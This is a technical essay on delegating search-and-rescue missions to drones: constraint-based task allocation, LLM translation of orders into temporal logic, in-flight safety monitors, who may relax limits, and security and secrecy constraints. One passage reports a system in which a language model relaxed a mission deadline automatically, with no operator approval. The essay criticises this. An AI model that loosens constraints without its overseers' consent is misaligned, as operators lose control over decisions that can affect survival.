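Drone 1 needs at least 600 seconds for its scan and drone 2 at least 750. The last leg can't start until both have finished, so it starts no earlier than 750 seconds and ends no earlier than 950. No choice of speeds and times satisfies all the constraints, which makes the mission inconsistent. Swapping the areas doesn't help, because drone 1 would need 900 seconds for area B alone.

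The operator could let drone 1 leave as soon as its own scan is done. The operator might also cap the scanning speed at 8 metres per second if the pictures are too blurred at high speed. The table gives the earliest possible times in seconds.

| Mission | Scan of A ends | Scan of B ends | Drone 1 arrives | Everything finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 600 | 750 | 950 | 950 |
| Drone 1 leaves after its own scan | 600 | 750 | 800 | 800 |
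| Original order, scanning at up to 8 m/s | 750 | 1,125 | 1,325 | 1,325 |
| Drone 1 leaves after its own scan, up to 8 m/s | 750 | 1,125 | 950 | 1,125 |

Only the second version meets the deadline, but it may still be unacceptable. If drone 1 was supposed to stay to relay drone 2's video, letting it leave at 600 seconds would lose the last 150 seconds of that video. The software can account for the operator's reason for choosing the original order only if someone has written that reason down as a constraint.

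Leaving out the speed cap creates the opposite danger. Without it, the original mission is consistent with a deadline of 1,000 seconds. Both scans have to end by 800 seconds, so drone 1 can scan at 7.5 to 10 metres per second, but drone 2 must fly at 11.25 or more. If the pictures blur above 8 metres per second, the drones can satisfy every written constraint without producing usable pictures of area B.

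### How the drones work out whether they can do it

In this example one person knows what both drones can do, but in a real mission the person writing the task may not know how fast each aircraft can fly or what other tasks it is committed to. The Linköping software therefore lets each drone supply its own constraints.

For a sequence, the condition that the contractor "can" do the task has this definition:

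Can(B, sequence of α1, …, αn) holds if, for every part αk, B can do αk or another agent accepts it, and all the constraints together are consistent.

The definition refers to itself, so the software applies it to each part in turn until only elementary actions remain. A drone can perform fly-to if some speed within its range satisfies the equation "end = start + distance / speed" together with all the other constraints. The software ends up with equations and inequalities in place of every "can". To find out whether the drones can do the mission, it then looks for values that satisfy all of them.

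The problem can be split between the drones, so no single computer has to hold all of it. In the timing example, drone 1 adds its speed limit of 10 metres per second and drone 2 adds its limit of 12, and the start and end times in the tree link the two limits. The drones exchange messages until they find values that work for both or establish that there are none.

The software repeats this check each time the bidding procedure assigns a task to a drone. In *Complex Task Allocation in Mixed-Initiative Delegation*, Landén, Heintz and Doherty call the search sound, meaning that it never returns an assignment that breaks a constraint, and complete, meaning that it always finds a valid assignment if one exists. It is complete because it eventually tries every possibility.

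That could take a long time, because ten tasks and four drones allow more than a million assignments. The search saves time by trying the drone with the best bid first, and by jumping back over several assignments at once when changing the latest ones couldn't help. In the worst case it could still take a long time, so a rescue crew would need a time limit. If the search runs out of time, the mission may still be possible, so the display should distinguish "impossible" from "nothing found yet".

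Doherty and colleagues illustrate the search with drones delivering supplies after a disaster. The first proposal takes 58 minutes, much longer than the operator expected, so the operator adds a 30-minute limit. The search undoes some of its assignments and eventually meets the limit by giving three deliveries to an idle drone assigned to another operator. The person approving the new plan would need to see both that it takes half an hour and that it uses another operator's drone.

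When no assignment works, the delegation fails, and the procedure has no step for explaining which constraints conflict, so the operator has to guess. In the timing example, the conflict involves area B, drone 2's top speed, the order of the tasks, the last leg and the deadline. Making area A smaller would not resolve it, because area A is not part of the conflict.

### What a consistent mission guarantees

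A solution to the constraints guarantees a valid plan only if the mission and the descriptions of the drones' capabilities account for everything that happens. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge this large limit. Suppose the deadline is 1,000 seconds and a headwind holds drone 2 to 11 metres per second. Its scan takes 818 seconds instead of 750, and the mission ends at 1,018 seconds. The solver's calculation was correct, but it used a top speed that drone 2 could not reach in that wind.

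An operator can allow for a delay by leaving spare time in the plan. The drones may also adjust their plans in flight, but they first need software that detects the delay.

Unforeseen events are normal in search and rescue, so the condition excludes much of what makes a search difficult. The check is still useful because it catches, before takeoff, missions that couldn't succeed even if everything went well, when the operator still has time to change the plan.

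### From plain language to a formal mission

Someone still has to write the mission, and they can use a large language model to produce it from an ordinary sentence. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists turning spoken or written commands into structured tasks as one of the most common uses of these models in drone work.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete system of this kind. It uses signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and conditions on measured quantities such as position. F[0,60] means "at some point in the first 60 seconds", and G[0,60] means "throughout the first 60 seconds". A language model writes the formula, and a separate planner looks for a flight path that satisfies it.

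The team trained a small model on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and tested it on 4,000 more. It produced exactly the right formula 98.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the same model without this training. In an outdoor test, the operator ordered the drone to search three areas within 60 seconds and stay out of five no-fly zones. The drone finished in time and found a person in one of the areas. This shows that the system can work, but one flight is too few to estimate how often it will.

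At an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one wrong translation in ten orders is about 18% if errors are independent. The test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, so the model would probably do worse with a real crew's hurried orders.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, counting a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula, even if it looked different. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, 91.0% of errands for a robot that visits places and moves objects, and 74.0% of sentences with complicated nested conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.2%, 88.5% and 73.3%. Each model had only one run, and none of the tests involved drones.

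Each of the rover's commands was built from eleven kinds of instruction that the researchers had defined in advance. The models' high scores on these commands suggest that a rescue service would get more reliable translations if it defined its kinds of order beforehand, much as the playbook approach does. But the tests also differed in other ways, which may explain the high scores.

Schön and colleagues take the idea further in their own translator, which doesn't rely on a model to write formulas. For the simpler orders, a small model answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is, and ordinary software assembles the formula from the answers. The translator was right on 95.4% of the rover's commands. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer small enough to carry on many drones, it took about a second per command and needed no network connection, which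 would be valuable in mountains without phone coverage.

The translator's formulas are always grammatical, but they can mean the wrong thing. If an order doesn't fit any of the questions, the translator returns a valid formula for some other order. The researchers also designed it to work without asking the user for clarification, which seems wrong for a rescue. The model already calculates a probability for every answer, so a rescue version could ask the operator whenever two answers had similar probabilities.

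Other designers restrict the commands the model can write. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, in which a language model writes programs in a small drone language with commands such as take off, move, rotate and sense. TypeFly produces a program in under half a second, about ten times faster than systems that write unrestricted code. The restriction prevents meaningless commands, but the model could still write a valid command that sends the drone to search the wrong gully.

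For missions with several drones, software also has to organise a language model's output into a graph of tasks and dependencies before it can share the work among the drones, according to *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026). A task specification tree could serve this purpose, with the language model writing a first version and the constraint solver checking it.

### Catching a wrong translation

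Researchers can compare a translation with the correct formula in the laboratory, but nobody has that formula in the field. A grammar check catches malformed formulas, and the solver catches impossible missions. But if the translator drops one of the operator's requirements, the mission becomes easier to satisfy, so the solver is less likely to reject it.

One of Ping and colleagues' simulations shows this. The operator orders the drone to reach a goal, avoid two obstacles and visit one of two targets along the way. The formula requires the drone to visit a target and reach the goal, but doesn't require the target to come first. The planner happened to choose a path that reached a target first, so the flight looked correct. With a different map, the drone might have gone to the goal first.

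The formula for the outdoor search has a more serious weakness, which is that it doesn't specify how much ground the camera must cover. It requires the drone to be inside each of the three areas at some moment during the 60 seconds, so a drone that cut across one corner of each would satisfy it. A crew that relied on the formula could mark all three areas as searched when the camera had covered very little of them.

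The system's way of handling impossible orders is also risky. In another simulation, the order was to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle made that impossible. The solver identified the smallest set of conflicting constraints, which is the kind of explanation the Linköping procedure lacks. The language model then relaxed the deadline instead of the definition of the goal, the solver extended the deadline to 30 seconds, and the planner produced a new path. All this happened automatically, with no step for the operator to approve the later deadline.

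The system never relaxes constraints classed as safety-critical, such as avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones. But the deadline was not classed as safety-critical, even though someone's survival may depend on it in a rescue. Under the Linköping rules, the drone would have had to refuse the task or get the operator's agreement. A rescue service could keep the useful part of this design by having the solver explain the conflict, the language model suggest changes and the operator choose one.

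The ground station could translate the formula back into plain language so that the operator can check for missing requirements before approving it. Fixed rules would be safer for this translation than a second language model, which might hide an omission by adding what the operator probably meant.

The ground station could also show the operator the flight that would satisfy the formula with the least distance or effort. For the outdoor search, the map would show a drone crossing only the corners of three areas, and most operators would see at once that this wasn't a search. A planner that can minimise either quantity could produce such a flight without much extra work. Operators wouldn't need to read any logic, but crews would have to try the check to find out whether they notice subtler omissions, such as the missing overhangs in the gully.

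## Safety constraints and how they are monitored in flight

A mission that the operator has checked and approved can still go wrong in flight if the wind changes, a load comes loose or a helicopter arrives early. Some of these events only slow the search, but others could kill someone. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout the flight, or throughout one action, because breaking it could hurt people.

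A mission goal is a result the drone should achieve, such as finding the walker. A preference ranks acceptable plans, for example by favoring those that search the middle of the gully before the walls. When the drone can't satisfy every goal, preference and safety constraint at once, it can drop a preference without asking anyone and should report a goal it can't reach, but it shouldn't break a safety constraint to help the search. Software that treats a safety constraint as a preference with a very large penalty could break the constraint whenever the benefit elsewhere is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

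The same wording can express an efficiency goal or a safety constraint. "Finish by 21:30" is an efficiency goal if the crew's shift ends then, but a safety constraint if a helicopter will enter the valley at that time.

Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, use "safety constraint" more broadly, for any condition the drone must maintain, such as keeping hold of its cargo. They contrast it with a progress constraint, a condition the drone must achieve within a certain time, such as gaining height after take-off. Constraints that protect people can be of either kind.

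### Four constraints for the missing walker

As before, G means "always" and F means "eventually", with any time limit in seconds. An arrow means "if … then". The numbers are illustrative.

| In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the permitted area. | G inside(drone, area) |
| The battery always holds enough charge to fly home and land with a fifth left. | G (charge ≥ charge-to-get-home + 20%) |
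| While airborne, the drone stays at least 500 metres from the helicopter. If the helicopter enters the search airspace, the drone starts landing within 30 seconds. | G (airborne → distance-to-helicopter ≥ 500) and G (helicopter-enters → F[0,30] landing) |
| The drone releases a load only while it has a valid confirmation for that load and place. | G (releasing → confirmed(load, place)) |

The helicopter rule needs two formulas because the drone can't keep its distance from a much faster aircraft by itself. The landing formula is close to an example for emergency helicopters in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a thesis from the German Aerospace Center. Allowing the drone 30 seconds to start landing may be too generous. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, and another kilometre if the drone takes 20 seconds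 to descend. For the helicopter to be 500 metres away when the drone touches down, it must have been three kilometres away when it entered the airspace. If the drone starts landing within five seconds, 1.75 kilometres is enough.

Removing the deadline would make the landing rule impossible to break, because a drone that is still in the air might always land later.

Wording the release rule as "don't release until confirmed" would cause a different problem. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) uses a definition of "A until B" that also requires B to happen, so a drone that found nobody and correctly carried its load home would never have fulfilled the rule. The version in the table avoids this problem. It also ties the confirmation to one load and one place, so a "yes" from ten minutes ago doesn't authorise a drop on the next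 slope.

These formulas detect violations but do not prevent them. Doherty and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a helicopter's winch must stay up while the helicopter is moving. The flight software has to keep the winch up, and the formula only detects when the software fails to. For the release rule, detection comes too late to help anyone underneath. The release mechanism must therefore be unable to open without a confirmation, with the monitor as a second check.

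### From a plan to a stream of checks

The Linköping planner produces a plan that works if every action succeeds. Execution monitoring checks during the flight whether the actions are succeeding and the constraints still hold. It uses Temporal Action Logic, which also defines the mission's meaning, so each term has the same meaning in the plan and the checks.

Some formulas, like the four in the table, apply throughout the plan. Others belong to a particular action, and the software activates them when that action begins. During the flight, a program called DyKnow combines readings from different sensors into a series of states. Each state gives the value, at one moment, of everything the active formulas refer to. The monitor checks each new state and signals the program carrying out the plan as soon as a formula can no longer come true.

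Doherty and colleagues think a person should decide which differences between the planner's predictions and the drone's measured state matter. A simpler monitor that raised an alarm at any difference would do so constantly, since a drone that should be at 5 metres might measure 4.984. Their software can generate many of the formulas from the plan, including checks on what must be true before an action, what it should achieve and how long it may take, but the designer chooses which to switch on.

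Attaching formulas to actions also makes them more accurate. Suppose the drone must not lose a box on the way to its destination. A formula for the whole flight might require that a box attached above 7 metres stays attached until the drone descends below 4 metres. It would miss a box that falls off at 5 metres during the climb, and it would stop checking if the drone dipped below 4 metres for some other reason. A formula for the pick-up action can require the box to stay attached until the put-down action begins.

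### A load that reads as detached

The monitor updates its formulas by progression. It checks which part of a formula the latest state has settled, then writes a new formula for what must still happen. If nothing remains to be satisfied, the result is "true". If no future could satisfy the formula, the result is "false" and the monitor reports a violation. Otherwise it keeps the new formula for the next state, so it does not need to recheck earlier states.

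Take the rule "if the load reads as detached, it must read as attached again within 2 seconds", with a reading every half second. In temporal logic this is

G (not attached → F[0,2] attached).

R denotes this rule. While the readings show the load as attached, progression returns R unchanged. The table shows how R progresses from the first detached reading, at 10.0 seconds. Each time limit in the last column is measured from the next reading.

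| Time (s) | Reading | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | attached | R |
| 10.0 | detached | F[0,1.5] attached, and R |
| 10.5 | detached | F[0,1] attached, and R |
| 11.0 | detached | F[0,0.5] attached, and R |
| 11.5 | detached | F[0,0] attached, and R |
| 12.0 | attached | R |
| 12.0, if still detached | detached | false: violation |

At 10.5 seconds, the load again reads as detached, so R creates a second deadline. Because this deadline is later than the first, meeting the first also meets the second, and the monitor can discard the second. Discarding it keeps the formula short however long the flight lasts. Four detached readings in a row are acceptable, but a fifth is a violation.

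The rule is weaker than it looks. A load that reads as detached four times, attached once, then detached four times again can go on like this for the whole flight without breaking it. Doherty and colleagues suggest requiring the good readings to last. Here that would mean

G (not attached → F[0,2] G[0,1] attached),

so that within two seconds the load must begin a full second of reading as attached.

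The two-second delay before the alarm is there to tolerate a flickering sensor, since a fallen load won't reattach itself. A load falls about 20 metres in that time, so if the drone was hovering at that height, the load reaches the ground at about the moment of the alarm. The crew can learn from the alarm that the walker didn't get the supplies and roughly where to look for them, but the alarm can't protect anyone underneath.

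### What the Linköping group flew and what it simulated

Doherty and colleagues based the two-helicopter search and the supply delivery mentioned earlier on the December 2004 tsunami, when rescuers had to reach survivors in cut-off areas.

Two Yamaha RMAX helicopters, each 3.6 metres long with a maximum take-off weight of 95 kilograms, flew the search at a training centre for Swedish rescue services. The area measured 290 by 185 metres and contained eleven bodies, some of them people and others dummies at close to human temperature. One helicopter was assigned the area and delegated part of it to the other. Both took off and landed autonomously, flew about a kilometre each, and finished in ten minutes. The software found all eleven bodies and wrongly identified three other objects as people.

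That is a good result for the search software on a small, prepared site, but it isn't evidence that the monitor catches failures. Delivering boxes in real flights would have tested the monitor much harder, but delivery was only simulated because the winch and electromagnet for picking up boxes weren't ready. The simulator ran the real flight control software. The researchers made simulated helicopters drop boxes or fail to take off, and other failures occurred when the simulated boxes bounced and rolled away after landing.

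The tests on real helicopters covered only formulas about flight, and the aircraft were stable enough that little went wrong. Recovering from a dropped box was easier in simulation because the software could get the box's exact position from the simulator, whereas a real drone would have to find it.

A helicopter's onboard computer had more than enough power to monitor the constraints. At ten states per second, the monitor could keep up with about 2,500 formulas of the type "never false for more than a second", even with the most demanding sequence of readings. The missions needed a few dozen formulas at most, and obtaining the readings took more work than checking them.

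### Monitors from the safety paperwork

The Linköping formulas describe what a plan needs in order to work. A rescue service must also keep the commitments it made to get permission to fly, and engineers can easily lose track of these when moving from the application to the software. Schirmer tries to prevent this by sorting monitors into five levels based on aviation safety documents.

| Level | Example of a condition to monitor |
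|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner delivers a valid measurement at least once a second. |
| System | Acceleration readings match the change in speed. |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second. |
| Mission | The drone reaches each new waypoint within its time limit. |
| Operation | The battery still allows at least two different emergency procedures. |

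The lowest three levels come from standards for developing and assessing aircraft. Schirmer adds the mission level, and the top level draws on SORA, the risk assessment used in Europe. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues explain that the operation needs its own level because a drone that crashes once every thousand hours isn't a safe aircraft, but flying it over empty land may be safe. That argument works only while the land below is empty, so something has to check during the flight that the drone is still within the area on which the permission was based.

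Much of the process of turning the documented boundary of the permitted area into a monitor is automatic. The organisation's application includes a map file with the planned route and the area. The FencyCreator tool reads this file, lets an engineer set safety margins inside the boundary, and generates the monitor. The authority and the drone therefore use the same map. In the finished design, leaving the innermost zone triggers a first response, such as a correction by the pilot, and leaving the next zone ends the flight. The outermost zone is a buffer in which the drone can come down.

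Schirmer tested the boundary monitor in simulations of large cargo drones. Two designs with parachutes always came down within their 400-metre buffer. The third, a gyrocopter, cuts its engine and descends on a freely turning rotor. In a strong breeze, some of its flights ended beyond a 1,200-metre buffer. The simulations showed that the assumption about how far the gyrocopter would travel after cutting its engine was wrong. The service could correct for this with a larger buffer or a wind limit.

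Small rescue drones need much smaller margins, but losing flight area to margins is a worse problem in the mountains. A margin of 100 metres on each side would leave no room to fly in a gully 200 metres wide. FencyCreator warns the engineer when margins cut an area into separate pieces.

In a real flight with ten waypoints, another monitor checked whether a drone stayed within 10 metres of its planned route and came within 5 metres of each waypoint in time. The drone kept to the route until the mission ended, but it reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last. A search needs both checks, because a drone can stay safely inside its area while leaving part of the gully unsearched.

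Monitors can contain mistakes too. Schirmer applied a proof method to ten monitor specifications and found errors in four, although their authors had tested all ten on flight logs and simulations and considered them correct. One of the four was meant to warn about low fuel but calculated how much fuel the aircraft had used instead of how much was left. A similar mistake in the walker search would defeat the constraint on getting home.

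### Bad readings and false alarms

Even a correct monitor checks only the drone's readings, not its actual state. For example, it checks whether the drone's estimated position is inside the permitted area, so if the estimate is off by 10 metres, the drone can be outside without any alarm. A service can allow for ordinary errors by setting the monitored boundary inside the actual one.

Missing readings are more dangerous than slightly wrong ones. If the helicopter's position stops arriving and the software keeps using the last one, the drone may appear to be two kilometres from a helicopter that is already overhead. The separation rule therefore needs a second rule, such as "the helicopter's position is never more than two seconds old". In the language Schirmer uses, a person writing a monitor often has to specify a substitute value for missing data. This forces them to think about the problem,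 but they can still choose badly, and one of the errors the proof method found was a wrong substitute value.

Waiting for late data makes the readings more accurate but delays every alarm. Tolerating brief errors involves the same trade-off. Suppose a drone takes 3,600 readings while carrying a load for half an hour, and one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows the load as detached. A monitor that reacted to every such reading would raise a false alarm on about three flights in ten. Rule R ignores isolated errors, but it also delays a real alarm by two seconds, during which a detached load falls 20 metres. It would still raise a false alarm if a loose connector gave the wrong reading for three seconds.

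Doherty and colleagues argue that avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching minor failures, because a drone that keeps detecting a nonexistent failure may stop making progress. Their argument is about the drone, but false alarms also tire the operator, who may start dismissing them by habit, as can happen with approval requests. It would make sense to interrupt the operator only for alarms that need a decision and to log the rest.

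Comparing two sensors can also reduce false alarms. In a flight test at the German Aerospace Center, camera software looked for people near a landing site, and a monitor accepted a detection only if a laser scanner also found an object there. The monitor rejected a false detection. This filter would be risky in a search because the scanner might miss a person lying under a bush. Rescue crews would do better to keep unconfirmed detections and mark them as doubtful.

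### What the drone does after a violation

When a formula fails, the Linköping helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. It then carries out any recovery action attached to that formula and makes a new plan from its current situation. If the same recovery keeps failing, the software can try another method, drop some goals or ask a person.

Hovering is a poor response to two of the four constraints in the walker search, although it is a sensible default for a lost box. A drone that hovers because its battery is low uses up the charge it needs to get home, and one that hovers because a helicopter is near stays in the way. Each constraint needs its own response. The drone should turn back at the boundary, fly home or land when energy is short, descend for the helicopter, and keep the release mechanism locked without a confirmation.

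The alarm must also come before the drone reaches the real limit, so that the response has time to work. The energy constraint allows for this because it fails while the drone still has a fifth of its charge. For boundaries, Schirmer extended the monitor to estimate how many seconds remain before the drone would cross. An operator can do more with a warning 12 seconds before the crossing than with a message that the drone has already left.

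Responses can also conflict. One of Schirmer's example monitors covers an aircraft that might have to brake on the runway, open a parachute in flight or abandon a landing. Opening the parachute during a landing could be disastrous, so the engineer must show that no situation triggers two of these responses at once.

### The walker is just outside the permitted area

Suppose the drone is near the edge of its permitted area when the thermal camera shows someone lying 40 metres outside that area. The operator wants to identify the person and drop a radio, but the drone isn't allowed to fly there.

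Part of this conflict may be only apparent, because the boundary limits where the drone flies, not where it points its camera. The drone can stay inside the boundary, zoom in and send the walker's position to the ground team. That may be enough to identify the walker, though not to deliver the radio.

A drone that detects a warm shape 40 metres outside its boundary should wait inside and request permission to cross. It usually has no information about why the boundary is there, and a helicopter pilot may be flying close to it because the crew promised that no drone would cross. There is still a serious case for letting the drone cross by itself, since the hillside looks empty and the shape, though it may be a sheep, may also be a dying walker.

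Conflicts between two safety constraints are harder, because the drone may break one of them while it waits. Suppose the operator gets permission and the drone crosses to the walker. The helicopter then arrives early and approaches from the drone's home side. The drone has to land, but the only flat ground is outside even the extended area. It must break either the helicopter rule by staying in the air or the area rule by landing, and there may be no time for a person to choose.

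The service should therefore rank its constraints before the search. Separation from the helicopter would come first because there are people on board, so the drone would land outside the area and report its position. The battery reserve could come last over empty ground, where a forced landing would probably harm only the drone, but not over a road. Schirmer mentions a NASA design with a "moral compass" that selects the best behaviour when several violations conflict. An advantage of a short ranked list for a rescue drone is that the crew can read it and object to it beforehand.

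A fixed ranking will sometimes lead to a bad decision, such as sacrificing a drone over a busy road to avoid coming five metres too close to the helicopter for one second. This is a reason to let a person decide whenever there is time, and to use the ranking only when there isn't.

### Who may relax the limit

In the Linköping scheme, a drone needs its delegator's confirmation before it breaks an agreed constraint, but this doesn't settle whether the delegator has the authority to give it. A reasonable principle is that only whoever set a limit, or someone they have authorised, may relax it. Crossing the same boundary on a map can then require approval from different people, depending on who set it.

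| Why the boundary is there | Who may relax it |
|---|---|
| The operator divided the search between two drones. | The operator, after moving the other drone's boundary |
| The air group supervisor kept the next slope free for the helicopter. | The supervisor, after checking with the helicopter crew |
| The organisation's flight permission ends there. | The aviation authority, or a person the permission names for emergencies |
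| The radio link or battery reaches no further. | Nobody; the crew must move or send another drone |

The ground station should store the reason for each boundary with the boundary itself. Otherwise, the operator has to work out whom to call about it while someone is waiting to be rescued. A drone that passes part of its task to another drone can't relax a limit set by the operator.

A relaxation should be narrow and should end by itself. For the walker, the supervisor might open a strip 100 metres wide for ten minutes. The area constraint becomes

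G (inside(drone, area) or (extension-valid and inside(drone, strip))).

The drone must start back before the ten minutes are up, or it will break the constraint when the extension expires. If the radio link fails while the drone is in the strip, the drone still returns on time without a new command.

The record of a changed limit should contain the original limit, the new one, who requested the change, who approved it and on what authority, the reason, the start and end times, and the drone's acknowledgement. Keeping the original limit matters most, because if the new one overwrites it, an investigator can't tell whether the drone had permission before it crossed the original limit or got it afterwards.

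Engineers sometimes relax a safety constraint at their desks. An engineer tired of false alarms might change the two seconds in the load rule to five, and a load could then fall more than 100 metres before anyone was alerted. Such a change needs the same approval and record as moving a boundary during a search.

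## Security and trust written as constraints

The limits in the walker search so far depend on the drone taking orders from the right people, its reported position being correct, and the operator having good reason to rely on it. In 2010, Doherty and colleagues wrote that issues of safety, security and trust "can be formalized as particular types of constraints" on a delegated task, and repeated this in 2011 and 2013. If they are right, an operator could handle a forged command or an unreliable drone the same way as a deadline.

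### How far the Linköping papers go

The papers write detailed constraints on time, space and resources, including zones that a drone must avoid between two times. The operator can also improve security by restricting a task to one named drone and forbidding that drone to pass it on. But the Fukushima and supply missions contain no constraint on who may give orders, who may receive pictures or what a drone should do with a false command. In the prototype, as Doherty and colleagues describe it, all agents are equal, there is no fixed hierarchy, drones come and go, and every agent in the system can read the channel that carries requests. This openness is fine in a laboratory, but a rescue service that borrows a police drone would need to add restrictions.

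The papers treat trust in less detail. They take a task with few constraints as a sign of more trust, and the delegation procedure assumes that the delegator trusts the contractor's answer. It has no step for working out how much trust the evidence supports.

The claim is still true in a weak sense. A constraint in the mission language can be any logical formula, so an engineer can write "authorised(operator, task)" as easily as "has-thermal-camera(drone)". The solver can look up both facts in a table, but it can't check whether the person holding the tablet is the operator listed there, so the constraint is only as reliable as the source of its facts.

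### Permissions, pictures and lost links

Jamming blocks radio signals with noise, so commands or satellite positioning signals don't get through. False position signals make the drone calculate the wrong location. If someone hijacks the link, the drone receives that person's commands as if the operator had sent them.

Authenticating a command means checking who sent it and that nobody has altered it, usually with a secret key. A service might write these rules for the walker search, using the same notation as the safety constraints. The numbers are illustrative.

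| In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| The drone starts a task only if whoever delegates it has current authority over that kind of task. | G (starts(task) → authorised(delegator, task)) |
| The drone passes a task on only if the operator allows it, only to a drone on the mission list, and only once. | G (passes(task, other) → transferable(task) and listed(other) and times-passed(task) = 0) |
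| The drone sends pictures only to people with clearance to see them. | G (sends(picture, person) → cleared(person, picture)) |
| The drone obeys only recent, authenticated commands. | G (obeys(command) → authenticated(command) and recent(command)) |
| After 10 seconds without an authenticated message, the drone starts its lost-link instruction within 5 seconds, unless the link returns. | G (silence ≥ 10 → F[0,5] (lost-link or link-restored)) |

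**Authority.** The service needs a list of who may order what. For example, the operator may send either drone anywhere in the valley, and the observer may turn the cameras but not move the drones. If the secret key is tied to the tablet, a volunteer who picks up the wrong tablet still passes the check. People therefore have to sign in, and their authority should end with their shift. A drone that delegates part of its task can pass on only the authority it has received.

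Suppose the borrowed police drone relays video from the gully, and the rescue team may not want the police to see it. Encrypting the video between the searching drone and the team's ground station prevents this, because the relay can forward data that it can't read. Once the video reaches the ground station, the rule for the drone no longer applies. Someone with clearance could forward the video to anyone, so the service also needs rules about storage and copying. The American cities that turned down drone contracts were worried about this stage.

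A drone that loses its link often can't tell whether terrain such as a ridge is blocking the signal or someone is jamming it, because it receives nothing in either case. The crew can list in advance the places where it expects the link to drop. If a gully is on the list, the crew might instruct the drone to keep searching there for up to three minutes after losing the link and then fly home. If the link dropped anywhere not on the list, the drone would start home immediately.

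A drone that flies home after losing its link usually climbs to clear the ridges, but it no longer receives the helicopter's position, so it could climb into the helicopter's path. The service should set the route and height for the flight home before take-off and give them to the helicopter crew.

A drone that has the wrong position can't fly home reliably. The safety margin inside the boundary allows for ordinary position errors, but someone who supplies false positioning signals may be able to choose a larger error that the monitor won't detect.

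Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, propose that a drone work out its location from nearby drones instead of relying on satellite signals that may be false. In the walker search, the software could compare the two position estimates and treat the drone's position as doubtful if they differ by more than 20 metres. The drone would then use its camera to hold still and land on clear ground instead of flying home. With only two drones, a mismatch may not show which one has the false position.

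A person can also check the drone's position, for instance by matching the video to a map. In *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019), an advisory system decides when to ask the operator for such a check. The method calculates bounds on the probability that the drone reaches its target if the operator does at most a given number of checks. Because every check takes attention away from the search, a service could use a calculation like this to decide whether one more check would add enough security to justify the interruption.

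### Why a flight log can't prove that a location stayed secret

An investigator can find a violation of any rule in the table by examining the complete record of one flight. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one run of a system a trace, and a condition on individual traces a trace property. One of their examples is access control, which requires that whoever requests an operation has the right to perform it. They show that confidentiality is not a trace property.

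Suppose the missing walker is hiding from a violent former partner, who is watching the valley from the road. The drone finds the walker on the east slope, stops its sweep and hovers there for two minutes. It obeys the rule to send pictures only to the rescue team, but its hovering shows the former partner where to look.

Now suppose the drone runs different software that makes it hover over the same spot for two minutes on every flight to transmit its data. With the walker in the same place, it could produce an identical log, but the former partner would learn nothing from the hover. An investigator with only the log can't tell which software was running. To find out whether the flight revealed the walker's location, the investigator has to know what the drone would have done if the walker had been somewhere else.

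Clarkson and Schneider call a condition of this kind a hyperproperty. If T is the set of all flights that the drone could make, the two kinds of condition are:

- Trace property P: T ⊆ P, so every flight has to be acceptable by itself.
- Hyperproperty H: T ∈ H, so the set of possible flights has to be acceptable as a whole.

Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, a temporal logic that can compare traces. In a similar notation, the secrecy rule for flights that find the walker might be

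for every flight π there is a flight π′ such that place(π) ≠ place(π′) and G (view(π) = view(π′)).

This constraint requires that, for any flight an outsider sees, the drone could have made another flight that looked the same with the walker somewhere else. This is stricter than most searches need, because rescuers eventually reach the walker in plain view. A service could require the two flights to look the same only until the ground team arrives.

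The rule doesn't fit the constraints that the Linköping solver handles, because the solver looks for one schedule that satisfies every condition, while secrecy depends on all the schedules the drone might follow. This matters for adjustable autonomy because removing some of the drone's options can break secrecy, although it can't make an acceptable flight violate a safety constraint. Suppose the mission lets the drone hover over the gully, the slope or the car park before it goes home, wherever the walker is. An outsider learns nothing from the choice. If a programmer then makes the drone always hover over the walker, the mission still allows every flight, but an outsider can now tell where the walker is. Clarkson and Schneider warn that, for programs in general, a more specific version of a secure design can be insecure.

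A rescue service can use software to compare logged flights, but it can't tell from logs alone whether a drone meets the secrecy rule. The matching flight that the rule requires could be possible even if no drone has ever flown it, so its absence from the logs doesn't show that the rule is broken. Engineers therefore need a formal model of everything the drone could do. Model checking automatically examines every behaviour of such a model and can decide rules like this one if the model is finite, though Finkbeiner explains that the work grows steeply each time a formula alternates between "every flight" and "some flight".

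A stricter rule requires any two flights with the same public instructions to look the same from outside. This is easier to check, because a monitor can store earlier flights, compare each new one with them and report a violation as soon as two differ. However, the rule is probably too strict for a rescue, because a gust of wind could make harmless flights look different and the drone would not be allowed to react visibly when it finds someone.

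The choice of logic also affects which secrecy requirements can be expressed. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) points out that HyperLTL can express some forms of opacity, the property that an outsider can't be sure of a secret, but not the form that concerns what the outsider can be sure of at each moment, because a HyperLTL formula quantifies over traces only at its start. Finkbeiner describes a richer logic in which an outsider knows something at a given moment if it is true in every possible run that matches what they have seen so far. Secrecy under this definition is still weak protection, since an outsider who is 99% sure of a secret doesn't count as knowing it.

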